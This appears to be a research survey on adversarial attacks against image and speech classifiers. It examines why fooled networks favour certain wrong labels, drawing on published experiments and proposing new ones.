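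Hou and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The network then labelled more than 40% of the dogs as cats and more than 40% of the cats as dogs, whereas an even spread over the nine wrong classes would have put about 11% in each. The two classes also lay close together in a two-dimensional map of the network's last-layer features. A network trained with extra emphasis on such similar pairs labelled only 30.6% of the attacked dogs as cats. That fits the explanation that attacked images tend to get the label of a similar class, although some of the drop could have come from the new network labelling more dogs correctly.

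### Digits have different destinations, but some are popular

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) give the clearest breakdown by true class in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*. They attacked a network on the 10,000 MNIST test digits with the fast gradient sign method, shifting pixels by 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1. The table shows the two most common wrong labels for each digit, as shares of all images of that digit.

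| True digit | Most frequent wrong label | Second most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (69.1%) | 8 (8.2%) |
| 1 | 8 (52.4%) | 2 (12.3%) |
| 2 | 5 (34.1%) | 8 (20.8%) |
| 3 | 5 (27.2%) | 2 (19.2%) |
| 4 | 8 (57.1%) | 2 (11.0%) |
| 5 | 8 (34.1%) | 2 (14.2%) |
| 6 | 8 (30.7%) | 2 (21.7%) |
| 7 | 8 (38.5%) | 2 (31.4%) |
| 8 | 5 (38.0%) | 2 (20.1%) |
| 9 | 2 (33.6%) | 7 (21.0%) |

The destination clearly depends on the digit, since 69% of the 0s became 5s but only 8% of the 1s did. Yet only three labels appear in the first column of destinations, so neither simple prediction fits. After adjusting for the number of images of each digit, 8 received about 30% of all fooled images, 5 about 24% and 2 about 19%, while 6 received just over 1%. An even spread would have given each label about 10%.

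We can compare the two effects by guessing which wrong label each fooled image received. Always guessing 8 would be right for 30% of the images, while guessing the most frequent wrong label for each image's true digit would be right for 46%. So the true digit adds a lot of information, but a good part of the pattern is there without it.

Whether 8 counts as dominant depends on the definition. Under the thresholds of Vadillo and colleagues, 8 is dominant by number of classes, because it receives at least a third of the images of four of the nine other digits (1, 4, 5 and 7). But it receives only 30% of all the images that were not originally 8s, just short of a third.

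The size of the perturbation may explain some of this popularity, because the attack takes one large step and can jump over the nearest region. For one image of a 1, a step of 0.05 left the label unchanged, 0.1 turned it into a 7 and 0.2 turned it into an 8. Something like a default label may also contribute, since the MNIST network that Borji and Lin tested labelled most noise images "8".

In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) attacked another MNIST network using 40 smaller steps, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The network labelled 39.3% of the 0s as 6s and 39.5% of the 7s as 3s, compared with only 3.7% and 4.7% in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. The network, the attack and the size limit all differed, so it isn't clear which of them changed the labels.

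Zheng and colleagues think that an attack favours digits that can be drawn using the original strokes. They trained a second network to turn the features at each layer back into a picture of a digit. Over successive layers, the pictures of an attacked 0 gradually became a 6 that kept most of the 0, and those of an attacked 7 became a 3 that looked like a bent 7. This explanation also relies on similarity between classes, but on similarity as the layers of a particular network process it.

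### Predicting the popular labels from distances

If similarity decides which wrong label an attacked input gets, it should be possible to predict the common wrong labels before attacking. Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, using several measures of the distance between classes. The best measure was the number of steps needed to get from an example of one class to an example of the other, where each step goes from an example to one of its nearest neighbours.

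They turn these distances into a score for each possible wrong label:

$$S(b)=\sum_{c\neq b}P(b\mid c),\qquad P(b\mid c)\propto\frac{1}{d(c,b)}$$

where d(c, b) is the average number of hops from class c to class b. The labels with the highest scores are the ones they expect an attack to produce most often.

A class that is fairly close to many others scores well, so this is close to a test of whether attacked inputs tend to be given the labels of central classes. But because the formula uses 1/d, a class with a few very close neighbours can outscore one at a moderate distance from everything, so a high score is not quite the same as being nearest to the average of the class means.

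Pan and colleagues predicted which four of ten classes were most susceptible and tested the prediction with the fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, the prediction was 99.9% accurate for a ResNet-32 and 94.4% for a second network. It was 64.8% accurate on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and 55.3% on MNIST. Picking four classes at random would be about 40% accurate.

The CIFAR-10 result suggests that even single-input attacks can concentrate on a few labels, and that the layout of the classes helps determine which ones. But four labels out of ten is far from a single default, and the experiment used only one kind of attack. On MNIST, almost every class was susceptible, and different digits were mistaken for different labels. Pan and colleagues link the poor prediction on MNIST to the layout of its classes, which were clearly separated on a two-dimensional map, while those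 of CIFAR-10 overlapped.

### What a chosen label costs

Fooled networks can favour an average label only if the perturbation needed to reach it is not much larger than the one needed to reach the nearest wrong label. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in size. They used photos of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photos of food in 30 classes, and computer-generated pictures classified by which of ten image generators made them. They shrank the images in each collection to four resolutions, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained separate networks for each resolution.

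For the most robust network in each case, they found the perturbation size at which an attack succeeded on 90% of the images, first for any wrong label and then for each chosen label. They report these sizes as squared errors, so the table gives the square roots of the ratios, which compare the lengths of the perturbations.

| Image collection | Average chosen label, 64 pixels | Average chosen label, 400 pixels | Hardest chosen label, 64 pixels | Hardest chosen label, 400 pixels |
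|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 1.95 times | 1.50 times | 2.50 times | 1.77 times |
| Food | 1.89 times | 1.62 times | 2.34 times | 2.10 times |
| Generated pictures | 1.86 times | 1.97 times | 2.54 times | 2.55 times |

Across all four resolutions, a chosen label needed a perturbation about 1.5 to 2 times as long on average, and about 1.7 to 2.5 times as long for the hardest label. The ratio usually fell as the resolution rose, but not for the generated pictures, where the perturbations at the highest resolution were extremely small.

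Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the extra cost is limited under idealised conditions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every label's region fills at least a share V₀ of the input space, controlling the label adds no more than about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

to the distance that their theory allows for an untargeted attack. For V₀ = 1% this is 1.2, however many pixels the image has. The conditions are doubtful, though. In the speech network, for example, "silence" seems to fill almost the whole input space. The theorem also needs the images of each class to be spread smoothly over the input space, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a tiny part of it. The measured ratios are better evidence than the theorem.

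An attack that stops at the first boundary will usually reach a similar class, because this can save half the distance or more. But the ratios are small enough that an attacker allowed a larger perturbation can reach other classes too. The universal perturbation for CaffeNet was about 40 times as long as the typical distance from a photo to its nearest boundary. Even if reaching a chosen label requires several times more distance with 1,000 labels than with 30, a perturbation of that length made separately for each photo could probably move most photos to almost any label. An attack of that size is therefore restricted by having to use the same perturbation for every photo, and hardly at all by the nearest boundary.

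Some label changes can still be much harder to cause than these ratios suggest. Wei and colleagues also ran a targeted attack that turned chosen pixels fully white, up to 15% of the image. The attack got 97% of the 1s classified as 8s but only 0.1% classified as 0s. Its average success rate across the other digits was 66% when the target was 2 and less than 1% when the target was 0. This attack can only brighten pixels, so it is a harsher test than one that can change every pixel slightly in either direction.

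### How similar classes can create an overall favourite

A label can be common overall even if some kinds of input never receive it. Suppose an attack fools a network on 100 images from each of six classes. The network labels 60 of the cats, 50 of the wolves and 40 of the foxes as dogs. It labels the dogs as cats, wolves or foxes, the ships as trucks, and the trucks as ships. "Dog" then receives 150 of the 600 images, or 25%, when an even spread would give it about 17%. Yet no ship or truck is labelled "dog", so "dog" is not a default for the network as a whole.

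This preference depends on images changing label more often in one direction than the other. If the network mistook cats for dogs as often as dogs for cats, neither label would gain on the other. Many of the label changes on MNIST are very uneven. For example, 69.1% of the 0s became 5s, but only 4.7% of the 5s became 0s. In the targeted attack, 94.4% of the 9s became 7s, but only 20.8% of the 7s became 9s.

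The distance between two classes is the same in both directions, but one class can be another's nearest neighbour without the reverse being true. If three class means lie at 0, 2 and 3 on a line, the class at 2 is the nearest neighbour of both the others, while its own nearest neighbour is the class at 3. If fooled images take the label of the nearest class, images from both the other classes will be labelled as the class at 2, and its own images will all be labelled as the class at 3. This is a local version of the central-class idea, because the effect depends only on a class's neighbours and the class need not be near the average of all the classes.

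The resulting label also depends on the label list. Canines make up 130 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and about 16% of the adversarial examples that Ozbulak and colleagues collected had a canine label both before and after the attack. An attack can therefore often produce some breed of dog without favouring any particular breed.

### A direct comparison

The best test would run both kinds of attack on the same network, with the same inputs and the same size limit. Park and colleagues compared the two kinds only for targeted attacks. An untargeted version could work as follows:

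1. Choose equal numbers of correctly classified inputs from every class.
2. Attack each input separately, once stopping at the first wrong label and once using the full size limit.
3. Build several universal perturbations from other inputs, using the same loss and the same limit.
4. For each attack, count the wrong labels separately for every true class. When comparing how popular the labels are, leave out the inputs that belong to the label in question.

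If the network has an average label, that label should be the most common one for nearly every true class under all three attacks. If the results instead depend on similar classes for single-input attacks and on shared directions for universal attacks, the most common label should change with the true class in step 2 and stay mostly the same in step 3.

The two versions of step 2 separate the effect of a perturbation's size from the effect of sharing it across many inputs. If the full-size single-input attack also sent most classes to one label, a large perturbation would be enough to produce a dominant label. If its labels still varied with the true class, the dominance would come from sharing the perturbation.

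Researchers could also gradually increase the number of inputs that share a perturbation, as Park and colleagues did with targeted perturbations. Doing this with untargeted perturbations would show how many inputs must share one before an input's true class no longer predicts which wrong label it gets.

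## Whether the network or the attack picks the label

If a dominant label is an average or default of the trained network, it should stay the same however the attacker finds the perturbation. If several directions are about equally effective, details such as the attack's objective or its sample images could determine which direction it follows, and therefore which label dominates. The experiments support a mixture of these explanations, in which the network makes some labels much easier to reach than others, but the attack and its sample images often determine which of them dominates.

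### Barring the favourite label

Vadillo and colleagues barred the classes that usually dominated when they attacked their speech network. DeepFool ignored a barred class when it looked for the nearest boundary, and the attack discarded any step that moved the current clip into that class. They made ten runs with "left" barred and ten with both "left" and "unknown" barred. The table compares these with the ten unrestricted runs.

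| Barred classes | Leading wrong label, by number of runs | Leading label's share of fooled clips | Average fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | left 6, unknown 3, up 1 | 50% to 94% | 37.94% |
| Left | unknown 9, up 1 | 69% to 97% | 34.90% |
| Left and unknown | up 7, right 2, go 1 | 77% to 95% | 33.75% |

Barring a favourite label produced a new favourite instead of spreading the clips more evenly across labels, and it weakened the attack by only about four percentage points. Vadillo and colleagues suggest that preventing dominant classes could make attacks stronger, since inputs already in a dominant class are almost immune. Barring particular classes doesn't achieve this, because inputs in the class that takes over become almost immune in turn.

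The six unrestricted runs led by "left" fooled the network on 38% to 46% of the clips, and the other four on 30% to 35%. If the leading label made no difference, the six "left" runs would have the six highest ratios by chance only once in 210 times. The other four averaged 33.0%, slightly less than the runs with barred classes, so the loss from barring classes came mainly from the absence of the strong runs that "left" would have led.

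The attack also doesn't reliably find its best label. Four of the ten unrestricted runs ended on a weaker one, although "left" was available. Only the order of the clips is random in the algorithm, so the first few clips may determine that a whole run ends on "unknown".

The barred runs also count against the idea that the network labels speech "left" whenever a perturbation garbles it. If it did, many clips should have been labelled "left" even without any step towards that label. But when only "left" was barred, just 1% to 20% of the fooled clips received it. The test isn't perfect, because discarding steps that led to "left" may also have steered the perturbation away from it.

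The reverse test, which ranked classes by how many clips an imitation of each class fooled, predicts only part of the new order. "Up" came third in that test and usually took over once the top two were barred. "Stop" came fourth, with almost the same score as "up", but never led a run. "Right" and "go" each led runs despite coming sixth and seventh.

### Perturbations built from one class of photos

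On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues built each perturbation from photos of a single class, instead of barring labels, and tested it on photos of all classes. The attack still worked well. A perturbation built only from photos of quilts fooled VGG16 on 91.8% of the validation photos, compared with 97.4% for one built from all classes. The fooling ratio fell most on ResNet152, from 90.2% to 77.6%.

The dominant label was the same in most repeats of the attack with the same source class, but it changed when the source class changed. The paper's supplement shows this change for eight classes.

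| Class used to build the perturbation | Dominant label |
|---|---|
| Carbonara | brain coral |
| Quilt | candle |
| Miniature pinscher | Irish wolfhound |
| Accordion | peacock |
| Tow truck | dome |
| Scoreboard | pillow |
| Sussex spaniel | timber wolf |
| Shield | German short-haired pointer |

"Brain coral" would have been a wrong answer for all eight classes, but only carbonara led to it. Zhang and colleagues use this result as evidence against the large-region hypothesis. It is equally strong evidence against a central or majority class, since both are fixed once training ends.

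Similarity may explain some of the pairs, since both dog breeds led to another canine. But a shield also led to a dog, and an accordion has little in common with a peacock.

The additive model of logits can explain how the source class affects the label. Suppose a perturbation of the allowed size can raise brain coral's logit by 12 relative to the original label's, or candle's by 11. If both start 7 behind the original label on an average photo, brain coral ends up 5 ahead and candle 4 ahead, so an attack built from mixed photos works better by raising brain coral's logit. On quilts, candle might start only 5 behind and brain coral 8 behind. Candle then ends up 6 ahead and brain coral 4 ahead, so an attack built from quilts raises candle's logit instead. This perturbation still puts candle 4 ahead on an average photo, so it also fools the network on other classes.

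The list of possible dominant labels seems fairly long. If each attack's dominant label were drawn at random from the same ten labels, eight attacks would produce eight different labels less than 2% of the time. With twenty labels, this would happen about 20% of the time. This estimate would be misleading if Zhang and colleagues chose the eight classes to illustrate the variety. They also don't report what share of photos received each dominant label.

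An attacker can stop the effect from spreading to other classes, but only by making this part of the objective. In *Label Universal Targeted Attack*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019) designed perturbations that make the network give photos from one source class a label the attacker chooses. Half of the photos in each batch come from other classes, and the objective includes a term for keeping their labels correct. Zhang and colleagues' objective had no such term, and their single-class perturbations fooled the network on most photos of every kind.

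### The same network under different attacks

Ye and colleagues repeated their attack several times in each setting and found a stable dominant label. This is a mild test of stability, because their attack always starts from a perturbation of zero and averages over batches of 32 photos. The speech attack also starts from zero, but it processes one clip at a time, so the order of the clips probably matters more. Random starting perturbations would be a stricter test. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) starts from random noise, but it reports fooling ratios and not labels.

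It is also unclear whether the five GoogLeNet perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared had different dominant labels. The perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another, but Park and colleagues doubt that this shows real variety. When they built several perturbations for the same target class from different starting points, the perturbations looked alike, and penalising similarity mostly rearranged the same patterns. Two perturbations with the same pattern in different places can be nearly at right angles and still lead to the same label.

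Changing the attack's objective or the photo collection has mixed effects on the label. The table compares the labels from *FG-UAP* with those from Ye and colleagues, whose attack has a different objective. They also ran their attack on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Both papers used ready-made networks from the same software library, so they probably attacked identical copies.

| Network | *FG-UAP*, ImageNet photos | Ye and colleagues, ImageNet photos | Ye and colleagues, COCO photos |
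|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | brain coral | sock | church |
| VGG19 | brain coral | common iguana | common iguana |
| ResNet152 | theater curtain | theater curtain | theater curtain |
| DenseNet121 | not tested | carton | theater curtain |

ResNet152 behaves as if it had a fixed default label. Two objectives and two photo collections all led to "theater curtain", one of a thousand possible labels. VGG16 had a different label in each column. A network can therefore have one label that is clearly the easiest to reach, or several that are so similar in difficulty that the result depends on the attack.

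The objective also affects how strongly the perturbation's label dominates. Ye and colleagues tried three measures of similarity between the two sets of logits on VGG19. When they compared only the direction of the logits, 92.93% of the perturbed photos received the perturbation's own label. With ordinary distance the share was 30.40%, and with a measure that treats the logits as probability distributions it was 9.24%.

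There is less evidence about how the size limit affects the label. The ImageNet attacks in the table all allow each pixel to change by up to 10 out of 255, so their agreement on ResNet152 might not hold at other limits. In the 2026 filter experiment, the leading label changed with the strength of the distortion, but the filter weights changed as well.

### Differences between networks

The top label varies across networks in *FG-UAP*, which shows that architecture or training matters. The experiment can't separate the two because it used only one trained copy of each network.

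The same perturbation can fool two networks that have different dominant labels. The *FG-UAP* perturbation for ResNet152, whose dominant label is "theater curtain", fooled VGG16 on 86.05% of photos. The one for GoogLeNet fooled VGG16 on only 76.06%, although GoogLeNet and VGG16 share the dominant label "brain coral". The paper doesn't report which labels the transferred perturbations produced.

Some labels may have an advantage on many networks because a faint texture can imitate the objects they name. Zhang and colleagues made a checkerboard with squares two pixels wide, without using any network or photos. Most networks classified the checkerboard alone as "window screen", and real window screens contain a similar grid. "Window screen" was also the leading label in the fainter version of the 2026 filter attack. Brain coral and iguana skin have fine repeated textures too, although "sock"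 and "carton" fit this idea less well.

Robust training could change the dominant label by making a network less sensitive to such faint patterns. Park and colleagues built a perturbation that made an ordinary network label photos "bird". An adversarially trained network didn't respond to it, even when they made it much stronger. A perturbation built for the robust network needed an L2 norm of 30, compared with 6 for the ordinary network. These attacks were targeted, so they don't show which label an untargeted attack on the robust network would favour.

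Recent work hasn't filled this gap. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* tests networks before and after a defence, but doesn't report which labels untargeted attacks produce.

### Which labels an attacker can impose

Targeted universal attacks can make many labels dominant, depending on which one the attacker chooses. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) reports that one perturbation caused 74.65% of ImageNet validation photos to be classified as "hen", and another caused 76.75% to be classified as "soccer ball". The average over ten randomly chosen target classes was 66.57%.

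On VGG16, as on the speech network, the preferred label is only slightly better for fooling the network than many others. The untargeted *FG-UAP* attack changed the labels of 98.45% of photos. When the researchers instead targeted ten randomly chosen classes, it still changed the labels of between 93.04% and 95.82% of photos, though not always to the intended label.

Some target classes seem harder to impose than others. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019) found "golf ball" easier to impose than "broccoli". But *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) found little difference between the ten CIFAR-10 classes overall, although "dog" and "ship" looked harder on VGG-19. The starting class can matter too. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) tested attacks from one class to another and found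 it easier to turn one dog breed into another than to turn perfume into a padlock.

A low success rate may reflect a weakness of the attack rather than a property of the label. For one of the ten target labels, an older attack made VGG16 assign that label to only 24.27% of photos, but the *FG-UAP* attack raised this to 77.35%. A ranking of labels from one attack therefore needs checking with another attack.

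The hardest label can also depend on the network. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* used CLIP to build perturbations for five CIFAR-100 classes and tested them on seven other networks. The "bicycle" perturbation succeeded on 93.6% of images on average, and the "road" one on 40.5%. The rate for "road" was between 14.6% and 26.5% on the five convolutional networks, but 93.1% and 87.1% on the two transformers. The paper suggests that some classes depend on colours or broad patterns that a small perturbation can't easily reproduce. This fits the idea that textured classes have an advantage, but the convolutional networks might be easier to push towards "road" with perturbations built for them.

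### Separating a fixed average from competing directions

The results for ResNet152 are compatible with a fixed average label, but those for VGG16 are not. On VGG16, being central could at most give a class an advantage that the choice of attack or sample images sometimes outweighs.

The views based on shared directions and on resemblance allow several labels to dominate, so they are incomplete without a way to predict which ones are likely to. Rankings from targeted attacks partly predict this, since brain coral was the easiest of the eleven targets tested on VGG16. But "stop" on the speech network shows that a high rank isn't enough for a label to dominate.

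An experiment could measure how much the network and the attack each contribute. Researchers would train ten copies of one network on the same balanced photos, with different random starting weights. They would then attack every copy with the same set of attacks, which would vary the objective, the size limit, the starting perturbation and the source photos one at a time. Two comparisons would matter most:

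- **Different attacks on the same copy.** Frequent agreement on the dominant label would mean that the trained network largely fixes it.
- **The same attack on different copies.** Frequent agreement would mean that the label comes from something the copies share, such as the training photos, the architecture or the attack itself.

If different attacks led to the same label on each copy of the network, but that label differed between copies, the random starting weights would be the likely cause. If the label usually differed both between attacks and between copies, it would depend on the particular combination of network and attack.

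Before the untargeted attacks, the researchers would record each copy's central class and rank all the labels by how easily targeted attacks impose them. They would then bar each winning label and attack again. If centrality matters most, the next winning label should usually be the class next closest to the average. If competing directions matter most, it should be the next label in the targeted ranking, even when that class is far from the average.
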